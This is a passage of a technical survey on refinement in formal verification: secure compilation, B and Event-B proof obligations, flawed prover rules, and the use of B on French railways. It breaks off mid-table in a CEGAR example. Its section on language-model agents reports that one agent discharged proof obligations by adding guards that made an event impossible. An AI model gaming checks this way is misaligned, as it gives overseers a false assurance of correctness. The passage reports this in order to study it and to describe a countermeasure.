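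Concurrency adds leaks that occur only during an operation. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel that increments a counter of attempted messages, then restores it if the policy forbids the message. The final state leaks nothing, but a thread on another core may have read the counter before the kernel restored it. The paper's method therefore requires each concrete step either to be undetectable or to correspond to a specific abstract step by the same thread, so that the policy allows both steps or neither.

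They applied it to a model of message passing in ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems in aircraft, and found two covert channels. In one, a sender receives an error when the recipient's queue is full. The recipient can therefore signal to a sender it is not allowed to communicate with by filling or emptying the queue. Discarding the message silently closes this channel, but the message is lost. The security checks added only 48 lines to an 848-line simulation proof, though the implementation they modelled had just 260 lines. Like the seL4 proof, the method does not accept specifications that leave visible choices open.

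### Secure compilation

Compilation is also a form of refinement, since it turns a source program into a more detailed one. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, notes that the refinement relation behind compiler-correctness theorems does not preserve security. For example, cryptographers write "constant-time" code, whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets, but mainstream compilers are known to break this property by introducing branches. Machine-checked proofs show that two verified compilers, Jasmin and a slightly modified CompCert, do preserve it.

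An older general criterion is full abstraction, which requires two source programs to be equivalent exactly when their compiled versions are. It is not sufficient. Barthe cites a fully abstract compiler, constructed by Marco Patrignani and Deepak Garg, that fails to preserve confidentiality. Carmine Abate and colleagues later proposed a family of stronger criteria, which also cover attacks by hostile code linked with the compiled program. In the strongest, for every attacker K_T in the target language there is an attacker K_S in the source language such that, for every program p and trace t,

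K_T[p↓] can produce t if and only if K_S[p] can produce t

where p↓ is the compiled program and K[p] is p linked with K. The two sides have equal sets of traces, so every hyperproperty passes, whether or not it is subset-closed. With "only if" alone, the compiled program might lose traces, and only subset-closed hyperproperties would be sure to pass.

This criterion is hard to meet, but recent work has done so for particular languages. *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves that it holds for programs with input and output written in F*, a language designed for verification. *zkStruDul* (2025) proves a version of it for terminating runs of programs in a language for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

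### When the source program has undefined behaviour

Compiler theorems usually make an exception for source programs with undefined behaviour. A C program has undefined behaviour if it performs an operation to which the language gives no meaning, such as writing past the end of an array. *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation* (Schlosser, Thibault and Hrițcu, 2026) states the usual theorem. If the compiled program produces a finite trace m, the source program has a trace m′ such that either m is a beginning of m′, or m′ follows m up to some point and then runs into undefined behaviour. In the second case, the abstract model in effect allows anything after that point, so the refinement still holds but guarantees nothing about the rest of m.

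To carry a property down to the compiled code, one must also prove that the source program has no undefined behaviour. This matters in practice because memory errors, a major kind of undefined behaviour in C, account for about 70% of high-severity security bugs, according to Microsoft and Chrome team figures reported by Schlosser and colleagues. Preconditions in B cause the same problem. Jaeger and Hardin specify a file-reading operation only for files that exist, and a valid refinement creates a new file containing a secret when asked for a missing one.

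Secure compilation can limit the damage from undefined behaviour by dividing a program into compartments. Undefined behaviour in one compartment may compromise that compartment, but the others keep their guarantees until they run into undefined behaviour themselves. Earlier machine-checked proofs went only as far as an idealised memory of separate blocks, with the isolation of compartments built in. Schlosser and colleagues extended the proof to flat memory. There, a compromised compartment can guess an address and read another compartment's code, and a monitor that checks tags has to enforce the isolation. Their theorem covers safety properties but not yet secrecy.

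### Too coarse or incomplete

False alarms, such as the one over the lift's timed lock, come from a loss of precision, which never makes a guarantee false for subset-closed properties. Murray and colleagues met this loss of precision in their work on seL4. In under 15 person-months they proved confidentiality for 98% of the functions in the abstract specification, but the rest of the specification was too vague about where information came from, so they had to add detail before they could prove anything about the remaining functions. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues present the finished proof in *seL4*, and it applies to 8,830 lines of C.

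A coarse model is more dangerous for hyperproperties that are not subset-closed. A vague specification can satisfy generalised noninterference while its implementation leaks information. Under seL4's stricter definition, the same vagueness makes the proof fail, which creates extra work but gives no false assurance.

A model that omits a behaviour, such as the coasting of the lift car, is unsound, and even a simple safety guarantee proved from it can be false. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of an airlock with the invariant that its two doors are never both open. B requires the invariant to hold before and after each operation, but not during it. A malicious developer can therefore write an operation that opens the first door, opens the second, waits, and locks the second again. This operation is a valid refinement because the model has no state in which it is half finished, but both doors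 of the real airlock are open for a while.

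## Proof obligations for stepwise refinement in B and Event-B

Jean-Raymond Abrial designed the B method and its successor, Event-B, for developing systems by stepwise refinement, starting from a model a few lines long. At each stage, a tool uses the text of the models to generate proof obligations, the formulas that someone must prove to show that the new model is correct and refines the previous one. These are essentially the conditions of forward simulation.

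Abrial's *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* (2010) teaches the method using the example of a narrow bridge between the mainland and an island. The bridge can carry traffic in only one direction at a time, and the total number of cars on the bridge and island is limited.

### A model with one variable

An Event-B model consists of machines and contexts. A context holds the constants and the axioms about them. A machine holds the variables, their invariants and the events that change them. Each event has a guard, which is the condition under which it may happen, and an action, which gives the variables their new values.

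Abrial's first machine treats the bridge and the island as one place. The constant d is the maximum number of cars allowed there, and the variable n is the number there now. The invariants are that n is a natural number and that n ≤ d. Initially n = 0, and there are two events:

- ML_out, in which a car leaves the mainland: when n < d, then n := n + 1
- ML_in, in which a car returns to the mainland: when 0 < n, then n := n − 1

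Write v for the variables, I(v) for the invariants, G(v) for an event's guard and E(v) for the values that its action assigns. The obligation for invariant preservation, called INV, is

I(v), G(v) ⊢ I(E(v))

The symbol ⊢ means that the formula on the right follows from those on the left. In words, if the invariants hold and the event may happen, the invariants still hold afterwards. (The axioms are also hypotheses of every obligation, but the formulas here leave them out.) For ML_out and the limit on cars, the tool generates

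n ≤ d, n < d ⊢ n + 1 ≤ d

which is true for whole numbers. The initial state has no predecessor, so its obligation is just 0 ≤ d.

Abrial first wrote these events without guards. The obligation for ML_out was then n ≤ d ⊢ n + 1 ≤ d, which is false when n = d, so the failed proof showed that the event needed the guard n < d. To show that the system never gets stuck, one must prove that at least one guard is always true, which here means proving n < d ∨ 0 < n. This fails if d and n are both 0, a case the requirements had not ruled out, so Abrial added the axiom d > 0.

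### Software in B, whole systems in Event-B

In classical B, a machine offers operations for other software to call. An operation has a precondition instead of a guard, and if the caller violates it, the specification does not constrain what happens. Developers refine the machine until it contains only constructs that a translator can turn into a language such as C or Ada. Butler, Salehi Fathabadi and Silva describe this structure as suitable for non-concurrent programs and Event-B as geared toward whole systems, including reactive and concurrent ones.

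An event in Event-B may happen whenever its guard is true, without being called. It may also describe something outside the software, such as a car driving off the bridge. The bridge model therefore covers the drivers as well as the controller. It assumes that drivers stop at red lights, and the proofs guarantee nothing if they don't.

Refinement can weaken preconditions and strengthen guards. A refined operation must work wherever the original precondition held, and it may also accept more calls. A refined event may happen only where the original event could have happened. Event-B refinements can also introduce new events to describe finer steps that the earlier model left out.

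### Adding the bridge

In the first refinement, three variables replace n: a cars are on the bridge heading for the island, b are on the island, and c are on the bridge heading back. The gluing invariant relates them to the old variable:

a + b + c = n

A second new invariant, a = 0 ∨ c = 0, makes the bridge one-way. The machine refines the two old events and adds two new ones.

| Event | Guard | Action |
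|---|---|---|
| ML_out: a car leaves the mainland | a + b < d and c = 0 | a := a + 1 |
| ML_in: a car returns to the mainland | 0 < c | c := c − 1 |
| IL_in (new): a car reaches the island | 0 < a | a := a − 1, b := b + 1 |
| IL_out (new): a car leaves the island | 0 < b and a = 0 | b := b − 1, c := c + 1 |

Let w stand for the concrete variables and J(v, w) for the new invariants, including the gluing invariant. A concrete event has the guard H(w) and assigns the values F(w).

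**Guard strengthening (GRD).** The concrete event may happen only when the abstract event may:

I(v), J(v, w), H(w) ⊢ G(v)

For ML_out, the hypotheses include a + b + c = n, a + b < d and c = 0, and the goal is n < d. Since c = 0, n equals a + b, which is less than d. For ML_in, the goal is 0 < n, which holds because n is at least c.

**Simulation of the abstract action.** When both events happen, the new states must again correspond:

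I(v), J(v, w), H(w) ⊢ J(E(v), F(w))

This is the refinement version of INV. ML_out adds one to a in the concrete machine and one to n in the abstract machine, so the gluing invariant requires (a + 1) + b + c = n + 1, which follows from a + b + c = n. The one-way invariant requires a + 1 = 0 ∨ c = 0, which holds because the guard implies c = 0.

Some refinements keep old variables instead of replacing them. There is then a further obligation, SIM, that the abstract and concrete events give each shared variable the same value. If M(v) and N(w) are those two values, it reads

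I(v), J(v, w), H(w) ⊢ M(v) = N(w)

There is nothing to check for SIM in the first refinement, because it removes the variable n. SIM applies in the second refinement, which adds traffic lights and keeps a, b and c. The guard of ML_out becomes "the mainland light is green", but the event's action stays the same, so SIM reduces to a + 1 = a + 1.

Another proof fails because the model does not yet prevent both lights from being green. An invariant states that when the island light is green, b > 0 and a = 0. If both lights are green and a car leaves the mainland, a becomes 1, and the attempt to prove that the invariant still holds ends at the goal 1 = 0. The developer has to add an invariant that one of the lights is always red, and change the events that switch the lights so that they preserve it.

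**New events refine "do nothing".** In the first machine, a car that drives from the bridge onto the island changes nothing. A new event must therefore preserve the correspondence while the abstract variables keep their values:

I(v), J(v, w), H(w) ⊢ J(v, F(w))

For IL_in, the gluing invariant requires (a − 1) + (b + 1) + c = n, which simplifies to the equation that held before the event, a + b + c = n. The bridge also stays one-way, because a > 0 implies c = 0. Steps like this are the stuttering steps that Lamport added to the hour clock.

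**A decreasing variant.** If new events could happen for ever without interruption, they could postpone the old ones for ever. The developer must supply a variant V(w), an expression that is a natural number whenever a new event may happen and that every new event decreases:

I(v), J(v, w), H(w) ⊢ V(w) ∈ ℕ

I(v), J(v, w), H(w) ⊢ V(F(w)) < V(w)

Abrial's variant is 2a + b. IL_in changes it to 2(a − 1) + (b + 1), and IL_out changes it to 2a + (b − 1). Both equal 2a + b − 1, so each new event lowers the variant by one. If no car enters from the mainland, the variant equals the number of new events still to come, because each car heading for the island has two left and each car already there has one. The simpler expression a + b would not work, because IL_in leaves it unchanged.

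**Relative deadlock freedom (DLF).** The refined machine may get stuck only where the abstract machine could. If G₁ to Gₘ are the abstract guards and H₁ to Hₖ the concrete ones, old and new, the obligation is

I(v), J(v, w), G₁(v) ∨ … ∨ Gₘ(v) ⊢ H₁(w) ∨ … ∨ Hₖ(w)

On the bridge, some event is always possible. If c > 0, a car can return to the mainland, and if a > 0, a car can reach the island. If both are 0 and b > 0, a car can leave the island. If all three are 0, a car can leave the mainland, because d > 0.

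DLF is optional in Event-B, since some systems are supposed to stop. It is also fairly weak. If we changed the first guard of ML_out to a + b < 1, only one car could be out at a time, even with d = 100, and every obligation would still hold.

### What happens without the test c = 0

Suppose a developer forgets the second guard of ML_out, so that a car may leave the mainland whenever a + b < d. Let d = 2, a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. This state satisfies all the invariants, with n = 2. It occurs when two cars cross to the island and one starts back.

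The weakened guard is true, since a + b = 1 < 2, but GRD fails because it requires n < d, which is 2 < 2. The abstract machine does not allow another car to enter here. If one enters anyway, a becomes 1 and there are three cars in a space for two. The one-way invariant also fails, because a and c are both 1 and two cars are facing each other on the bridge. The gluing invariant still holds, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 2 + 1, so checking it alone would not have revealed the mistake.

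A guard of a + b + c < d would satisfy GRD but would not preserve the one-way invariant. With d = 3 and the other values as before, a car could still enter while another is coming the other way.

### How provers discharge obligations

The obligations for the bridge are short, but one from a large project can have more than a thousand hypotheses, most of them irrelevant. The main prover of Atelier B, the industrial tool for the B method, combines hypotheses to derive new ones and uses a database of more than 2,500 rules to break the goal into simpler goals until it can accept each one outright (Lecomte, *The Atelier B Proof System and Its Improvements*, 2018). Rodin, the usual tool for Event-B, relies on over 600 proof rules, according to *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (2026). Both tools can also pass obligations to SMT solvers, general-purpose programs for deciding logical formulas.

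The share of proof obligations proved automatically varies widely. Lecomte reports 98% of 65,000 obligations for the software of one automatic metro, but 30% and 40% for Event-B models of a software sequencer and a smart-card device. People must prove the rest interactively. Lecomte estimates that an engineer proves about 16 a day, at roughly €35 each, so the metro's remaining 1,300 would take about 80 working days.

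In an interactive proof, the person supplies the idea that the prover lacks, such as an intermediate fact, a split into cases, or a value to show that something exists. Finding out why a proof failed can be harder. The model may be wrong, or the formula may be true but the prover too weak. An obligation covers every state that the invariants allow, so the formula may also fail only in states that the system never reaches. In that case, the developer has to find a stronger invariant.

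### Rules that users add

As a last resort, a user of Atelier B can add a proof rule. One of Lecomte's examples lets the prover replace "f restricted to S" with f when f is a partial function from S to T. This rule is true, but the prover would apply a false rule in the same way. An added rule is therefore an axiom until somebody proves it, and part of the trusted base of every proof that uses it. A single false instance can be enough to prove any goal, since everything follows from a contradiction.

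In one project in Lecomte's tutorial, automatic provers validated 85% of the 3,000 added rules, leaving about 450. People write proofs for such rules by hand, and other experts review them.

Expert review can miss errors, and Lecomte describes one from a train-control project. The model included a constant C that represented clock ticks over time and was specified by a long list of values. Because of a typing error, the list gave C(m+124) as both TRUE and FALSE. Lecomte had written a proof on paper that a constant with these properties existed, and two other experts had read it. Anyone could have used the resulting equation TRUE = FALSE to prove the whole project. An independent assessor caught the error.

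The rules supplied with the tool can be false too. Bergeron and Trélat (2026), in *BARReL*, found one in Atelier B's database. Its premise is

a ∉ 𝒫(X) ∪ {y}

where 𝒫(X) is the set of all subsets of X. The rule concludes that a has an element that is neither in X nor equal to y. Now let y be the empty set ∅, let X be the set of all non-empty sets of integers, and let a = {∅}. The premise is true, because a is not a subset of X and is not itself empty. But the only element of a is ∅, which is equal to y, so the conclusion is false. With this instance, Bergeron and Trélat could make the prover close the current goal from a contradiction. The correct premise is a ∉ 𝒫(X ∪ {y}), so the error amounts to a misplaced bracket.

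They also got Atelier B to accept that some integer is not an integer, by proposing the minimum of the empty set as an example. The tool generates checks that the expressions in a model are well defined, but they do not cover expressions a user introduces during a proof.

Their own tool, BARReL, translates Atelier B's obligations into Lean. Every rule then needs a proof that Lean's kernel accepts, and users must prove that a set has a minimum before they can use it. They must still trust the kernel, the translation and Atelier B's obligation generator. They also lose some automation. In a test case of six models, BARReL left more obligations for interactive proof than Atelier B did. For Event-B, *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* presents a separate implementation of the proof rules that can export its proofs for Rodin to replay. This gives some protection against programming errors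 in either tool, but not against a false rule that both contain.

### Language models that write refinements

Most of the skill in Event-B lies in choosing the refinements and finding the invariants, and researchers have begun to give this work to language models. PAT-Agent (2025), an early system, checks models by searching through their states (model checking) rather than by proof. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (*Event-B Agent*, 2026) adapted it to Event-B and asked it for an algorithm that finds the smallest value of a function. PAT-Agent produced a model that works only if the smallest value is 3, and the model checker did not detect the error.

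Their own system, Event-B Agent, also uses proof. GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, reads the requirements in English, divides them among refinement steps and proposes the gluing invariants. When the provers fail on an obligation, GPT-5 selects a repair to the Event-B model, the proof or both. The test set had 27 systems, including many classic examples that Abrial collected and that may well have been in GPT-5's training data.

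| Result on the 27 systems | Event-B Agent | GPT-5 with automatic provers only |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations discharged | 97.9% | 89.2% |
| Requirements modelled, with all their obligations proved | 93.8% | 69.0% |

The obligations specific to refinement were harder. Event-B Agent discharged 92.6% of them overall and 82.1% for the nine most complex systems. It took 74 minutes per system on average.

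These rates need careful interpretation because the system may change the model to complete a proof. Some of its repairs add axioms, which raises the same problem as user-added rules, and others strengthen guards. Each extra guard is an extra hypothesis in INV and GRD, so a strong enough guard makes both easy to prove, and an event that can never happen satisfies them trivially.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* from their earlier system, Event-B Agent, running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The task was to model selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and swaps it into place. To discharge an obligation, Event-B Agent added guards that allow the swap only if that element is already in place, so the algorithm gets stuck on an unsorted list. A proof of deadlock freedom would have exposed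 the problem.

Their new method, ProGS, builds that check into the construction. The language model first arranges the events as a tree of cases, and provers check that the branches at each node cover every state that the node covers. ProGS also fixes the axioms and invariants in advance, so the language model cannot add convenient ones later. This leaves some obligations unproved because a harmless lemma is missing. Unlike Event-B Agent, ProGS does not build a chain of refinements.

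On the same 27 systems, again with GPT-5.4 mini, repairs by ProGS reduced unproved obligations from 120 to 38. Event-B Agent went from 132 to 71 and needed about three times as many language model calls for each obligation it resolved. ProGS also scored higher on reproducing the runs of reference models, with 0.70 against 0.49. Much stronger language models are now available and would probably improve all these figures, but they too could satisfy an obligation by making a guard too strong.

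Wang and colleagues also tested ProGS without the tree checks. The share of obligations discharged rose from 96.7% to 98.2%, while the score for reproducing the reference runs fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

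## The industrial record of the B method and Event-B

The B method grew out of work on SACEM, a computerised train-protection system for line A of the RER, the Paris express network. Before SACEM entered service, people began to worry about the safety of its more than 60,000 lines of application code. The Paris operator, RATP, worked backwards from the code to a formal model in Z, an older specification language, with Abrial's help. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that this uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected before passenger service began in 1989.

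Engineers had to build the Z model by hand from finished code, so its value depended on how well they had read the code. B avoids this problem by generating the code from the model. *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012) attributes B's start in railways to the difficult experience with SACEM and to heavy investment by RATP, SNCF (the national railway) and a transport research institute. RATP then wanted B for Météor, the driverless metro line 14. Matra Transport, now part of Siemens, built the line, which opened in October 1998. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) cites Météor as a case where a company used formal methods because the customer required them.

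### What the projects proved and what they cost

Abrial's *Formal Methods* (2007) compares line 14 with the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, which opened in 2007. In both projects, B covered only the safety-critical software, about a third of the total. On line 14, this software ran and stopped the trains and opened and closed the train and platform doors. The table also includes Alstom's KVB, a train-protection system for SNCF described in the slides *The B Method*, and a typical train-protection program described by Lecomte and colleagues.

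| Software | Lines of B | Lines of Ada | Proof obligations | Proved automatically | Interactive proof (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVB (1993) | 60,000 | 22,000 | 10,000 | – | – |
| Line 14 (1998) | 115,000 | 86,000 | 27,800 | 91.9% | 7.1 |
| Roissy shuttle (2007) | 183,000 | 158,000 | 43,610 | 96.7% | 4.6 |
| Typical train protection (2020) | about 101,000 | – | 23,000 | 83% | – |

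The person-months are estimates that Abrial calculated by assuming 15 interactive proofs a day. Accounts of line 14 also differ. Leuschel, in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, gives 83% as the share proved automatically, and Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada.

The Roissy software was almost twice as large as line 14's but needed fewer interactive proofs, about 1,400 against 2,250. Abrial attributes this to a semi-automatic refinement tool, which Badeau and Amelot (2005) describe in *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*. Developers wrote an abstract model using sets and relations, and Siemens's tools applied standard rules to turn these into arrays and loops. For example, the abstract model has a set of occupied track blocks, and the refinement has a table with TRUE or FALSE for each block. The tool also writes the gluing invariant, which states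 that the set contains exactly the blocks marked TRUE.

These tools produced 118,000 of the 184,000 lines of B. The generated code was about 10% less efficient, which Siemens accepted in return for much lower development costs. Nobody had to trust the refinement tools, because their output was also B and was subject to the same proof obligations as a refinement written by hand. The developers added only 290 proof rules. An automatic prover validated 243 of them, and people validated 20 by hand and 27 with some help from the tools.

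The counts above date from before the shuttle opened. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives final totals of 74,867 proofs and about 236,500 lines of safety-critical Ada for the shuttle's two kinds of trackside computer. ClearSy, the French company that develops Atelier B, wrote this software for Siemens.

Most of the labour went into finding out what the software should do and writing it down precisely, and interactive proof took a fairly small share. At Roissy, the abstract model took 55% of the labour, and a third of that went on analysing documents and asking questions about them. Proof took about 27% of all labour, counting both the abstract and the concrete model. The split was similar on New York's Canarsie line, another Siemens project. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* (Mentré, 2014) gives 28 person-months for formalising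 the requirements and nine each for refinement, interactive proof and functional testing.

Two engineers on the Canarsie project, Didier Essamé and Daniel Dollé, concluded that B cost no more than conventional development, and less once they counted validation. This is plausible, since developers who use B skip unit testing, which checks each small part of a program separately. But the engineers were judging their own project, and nobody built the same system both ways to compare.

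### The claim that line 14 had no bugs

Engineers at Matra reported in 1999, when line 14 had been open for less than a year, that nobody had found a bug in the B software since the proofs were completed. Lecomte, Servat and colleagues repeated this almost word for word in *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007), as did Lecomte and colleagues in 2020. They say that no bugs appeared in functional validation, integration validation, on-site testing or passenger service. Leuschel adds that the software was still at version 1.0.

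All of these sources were close to the project or its tools. Matra built the software, Lecomte works at ClearSy, and Leuschel, who develops another B tool, was summarising a survey he wrote with Lecomte and others. RATP, as the customer, had less reason to exaggerate the method's success, though it had also invested in B. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert as saying in April 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time", which is a weaker claim than zero bugs.

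The original software's record ended in 2024, after just over 25 years. Siemens Mobility's *Metro line 14 in Paris* states that Siemens replaced the old automation system with a newer one, which began carrying passengers on 26 February 2024. RATP Dev (2024), a subsidiary of the operator, confirms the replacement. Yet ClearSy wrote in June 2024 that the software first developed in B "continues to guarantee the safety" of the line. The new system may well contain B-developed software too, but its record is short, and Sortiraparis (2026) reports that RATP is still adding functions to it, such as reversing trains.

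Twenty-five years without an accident would be weak evidence that the software met its safety target. For the most critical railway functions, the target is less than one dangerous failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Sabatier and Burdy (2013) make this point about their own work in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*. A system that failed dangerously once a century on average would still have a 78% chance of running for 25 years without a dangerous failure.

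The test results are more informative than the accident record, because most bugs would cause a failed test or a stopped train long before a collision. Abrial reports that the line 14 and Roissy software passed all its global tests, although nobody had tested the individual units. For programs of this size, that is strong evidence that the code met its specification.

The industrial record gives less evidence about whether the specification was right. The developers of line 14 had a requirements document written for the project. For Roissy, they adapted one from the shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and Abrial reports that this caused several problems that they discovered only while building the model. People also inspected the abstract model against the specification documents to look for mistakes that proof would miss.

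### Protecting the parts outside the proof

B software of this kind runs as a single task that repeats in a fixed cycle, every 350 milliseconds on line 14. The proofs do not cover the low-level operating system or direct input and output. They also stop at the last B model, so someone must ensure that the translation into Ada is right and that the computer executes the result correctly.

For Roissy, Siemens used a process it had created for line 14. Two translators each turned the B model into Ada, so that an error made by only one of them could be detected. The program then ran on a coded processor, a technique developed for SACEM in the 1980s. According to the railway magazine *Le Rail*, B protects the source code against design and coding errors, and the coded processor guarantees that the computer executes the program as the source code specifies.

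The coded processor stores redundant information with each value. In the simplest such code, it stores a number x as A·x, where A is a large constant. The sum of two coded numbers is still a multiple of A, but a random fault will produce a multiple of A only about one time in A. If the result is not a multiple of A, the system can stop the train. Multiplying by A alone would not reveal that the program had added the wrong two variables or used a value from an earlier cycle, so the coded processor also gives each variable a signature and a date. These checks catch hardware faults and can catch compiler errors, but they will not catch a mistake in the B model, which both translators would copy.

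A newer platform from ClearSy uses ordinary microcontrollers instead. Two different tool chains compile the same B model, and each of two microcontrollers runs both versions. If the four results differ, the faulty microcontroller restarts. The microcontrollers also regularly test their own instructions and read back their outputs to check that commands have taken effect.

Track data must be checked separately, because the software's proofs assume facts about the line, such as which block follows which, but the actual values come from a database. Leuschel points out that proven software is of little use if its parameters are wrong. For example, RATP extended Line 14 in 2003 and 2007, so if the software really stayed at version 1.0, the new track must have entered the system as data.

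Lecomte and colleagues report that checking around 100,000 items of such data against 1,000 rules by hand used to take more than six months, and that the data kept changing during the check. Since 2003, engineers have written the rules in B's mathematical language and had a tool evaluate them. One rule requires every signal in the territory of an interlocking (the equipment that prevents conflicting train movements) to be linked to that interlocking, and the tool lists any signal that breaks it. The check now takes minutes, not counting the time spent writing the rules. RATP's tool, OVADO, runs two separate evaluators so that one can reveal a mistake in the other.

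Data validation establishes, with no refinement and very little proof, that assumptions about constants hold for a particular railway. This result depends on the rules being complete and the database matching the actual track, so independent engineers reread each rule and test it on faulty data.

### Proofs about whole railways

Line 14's proofs linked a software specification to code. From 2010 to 2012, ClearSy worked at the system level on New York's Flushing line, where Thales was installing a new train-control system. Sabatier and Burdy describe a proof that the system's design prevents collisions, derailments at unlocked switches and excessive speed. The proof covers the algorithms for measuring speed and predicting braking distance, but not the code or the design of the interlocking.

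To prove that trains never collide, the team showed that every train always has a protection zone and that these zones never overlap. Every switch in a zone is locked, the zone has no obstacles, and the train can stop within it using its own brakes. The team then had to show that all this remains true whenever a zone changes. Extending a zone is fairly simple, but shortening one is delicate because the train may already be too close to the new limit to stop before it.

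The main product was a set of documents in plain English, the "book of assumptions", which lists everything the proof relies on and who can check each item. Some assumptions are about the software, and others are about drivers, brakes or the grip between wheel and rail. Half of the effort went into working with the designers to find the argument, a third into modelling and proof in B, and a sixth into writing and proofreading.

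Sabatier and Burdy give an example of what this reveals. When a signaller cancels a train's route, the switches ahead should stay locked if the train can no longer stop in time. A simple proof assumes that the driver can see the signal until the front of the train reaches it, and that the track circuit detects the train from that point. In reality, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before that point, and the circuit detects the train slightly after it. If the front of the train is standing between these two points, the driver can't see that the signal has turned red, and the interlocking hasn't detected that the train has entered the route. The proof's logic is valid, but its assumptions don't match the real track, and writing them down makes it possible to check this.

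RATP commissioned a similar study of Octys, a train-control system with interchangeable parts from competing suppliers. Experts had approved some of its safety constraints without written justification, because the suppliers wanted to protect their secrets. Bonvoisin explains that a future supplier could have misread those constraints, so RATP asked for a formal model that would derive them.

Running a model can reveal mistakes that proof misses. Leuschel describes work by Thales and the University of Düsseldorf on a B model of Hybrid Level 3, a proposal for running trains closer together under the European signalling standard. The team found more than 50 issues in successive versions of the specification, and in 2017 it used the model to control a demonstration with real trains. In another case, an Event-B model of a parsing algorithm had passed all its proofs, but trying to run it showed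 that its axioms contradicted one another, so the proofs established nothing. The contradiction came from a single wrong symbol, which required a function to reach every element of a set.

### Why B has stayed mostly in railways

B has been commercially successful in one market, communications-based train control, where Leuschel estimates that about 30% of systems worldwide use it. Most of the systems that use B belong to Alstom's Urbalis 400 family, which runs on more than 100 metro lines. Reuse helps explain B's success in this market, since a manufacturer can spread the cost of a model over many lines.

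Metro software also suits the method. Much of it consists of yes-or-no conditions, whole numbers and tables, with no parallel tasks. Badeau and Amelot note that their process does not handle floating-point numbers. Railway standards highly recommend formal methods for the most critical software. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when the methods make some process about ten times faster, as in their example of data validation.

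Smartcard makers used Event-B because security certification required formal models, but a later version of the standard required them only at a higher level. ClearSy also worked with the chip maker STMicroelectronics to refine a specification down to a circuit description. The circuit passed its product tests and had about as many gates as one designed by hand. But the modellers had to describe it at dozens of levels of detail, one model went through 190 iterations, and the work needed ClearSy's best people. ClearSy found no further customers for the approach.

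DEPLOY, a four-year European project that ended in 2012, tried to spread Event-B more widely. *D15.5 Final Dissemination/Exploitation Report* (Lecomte, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2012) describes its trials, which included a flight display and the instruction set of a microprocessor. But more than 200 replies to the project's survey showed that the typical user of Rodin, its Event-B tool, was an academic researcher. DEPLOY did help Siemens adopt ProB, Leuschel's tool, for checking railway data, and that application has probably had more industrial use than the trials outside railways.

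RATP tried B for interlockings and judged it not fully adequate, partly because the language was too different from what signalling engineers knew and partly because no supplier was using B to build interlockings. It chose model checking instead. Since 2010 RATP has also used automatic tools to prove safety properties of suppliers' finished software, whatever method the supplier used. This resembles the work on SACEM, except that a tool now does much of what people did by hand.

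Other formal methods have spread beyond railways, with successful uses in chip-making equipment and cloud security (Ter Beek and colleagues, 2024), so B's concentration there seems due more to its particular demands than to resistance to proof in general. B still looks secure in Paris. ClearSy states that Siemens developed the train-control software for metro line 1 in B, and Siemens Mobility (2025) won the contract to automate line 13 with the latest generation of the system already running on lines 1, 4 and 14.

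## Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

People who use B write an abstract model first and then add detail by hand. But often the detailed model already exists, as a chip design or a C program, and the task is to find an abstract model small enough to check and precise enough to prove the property. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) lets a tool do this automatically.

In this name, "refinement" means making the abstraction finer. The tool replaces a coarse abstract model A₀ with a finer one, A₁, then A₂, and so on, while the concrete model C stays the same. Each abstract model allows every behaviour of C, and each new one rules out some behaviour that C does not have. In the earlier sense of the word, C refines A₂, which refines A₁, which refines A₀.

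### The loop

The standard version comes from Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). It has four steps:

1. Build a coarse abstract model by putting the concrete states into groups. Each group is one abstract state. One group can step to another if any concrete state in the first can step to any concrete state in the second.
2. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds there, it also holds for the concrete model, and the loop ends.
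3. Otherwise the check produces a counterexample, a run of the abstract model that violates the property. Replay it on the concrete model.
4. If a concrete run matches the counterexample, report a real bug. If none does, the counterexample is spurious. Split the group where the replay got stuck, and go back to step 2.

Every abstract model in the loop is sound because of the rule in step 1, no matter how badly the tool chooses the groups. The tool forms the first groups from the conditions in the program text. For example, if the program tests whether x < y, the tool puts states where x < y is true in different groups from states where it is false.

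*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) traces the use of counterexamples to Robert Kurshan's work on hardware. Kurshan's method kept the variables closest to the property and let all others take any value at any time. After a spurious counterexample, it restored some of those other variables. Each variable was either fully present or fully absent, whereas splitting groups allows many degrees in between.

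### A worked example

Suppose an integer x starts at 0 and grows by 2 at each step, and x = 5 is an error. Since x is always even, it never reaches 5, but a tool cannot prove this by visiting every state because there are infinitely many.

The tool begins with one predicate (a yes-or-no condition on states), x = 5, which comes from the property. This predicate divides the integers into two abstract states, "x = 5" and "x ≠ 5", and the program starts in the second. The abstract model can step from "x ≠ 5" to "x = 5" because 3, a concrete state in "x ≠ 5", steps to 5. It therefore has a run straight from the start to the error.

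To replay this run, the tool starts with the set of concrete initial states, {0}, and computes the set of states reachable in one step, {2}. This set contains no state with x = 5, so the counterexample is spurious. It arose because the abstract state "x ≠ 5" contains both 0, where the program starts, and 3, from which it could reach the error.

Adding the predicate "x is even" puts 0 and 3 into different abstract states:

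| Abstract state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
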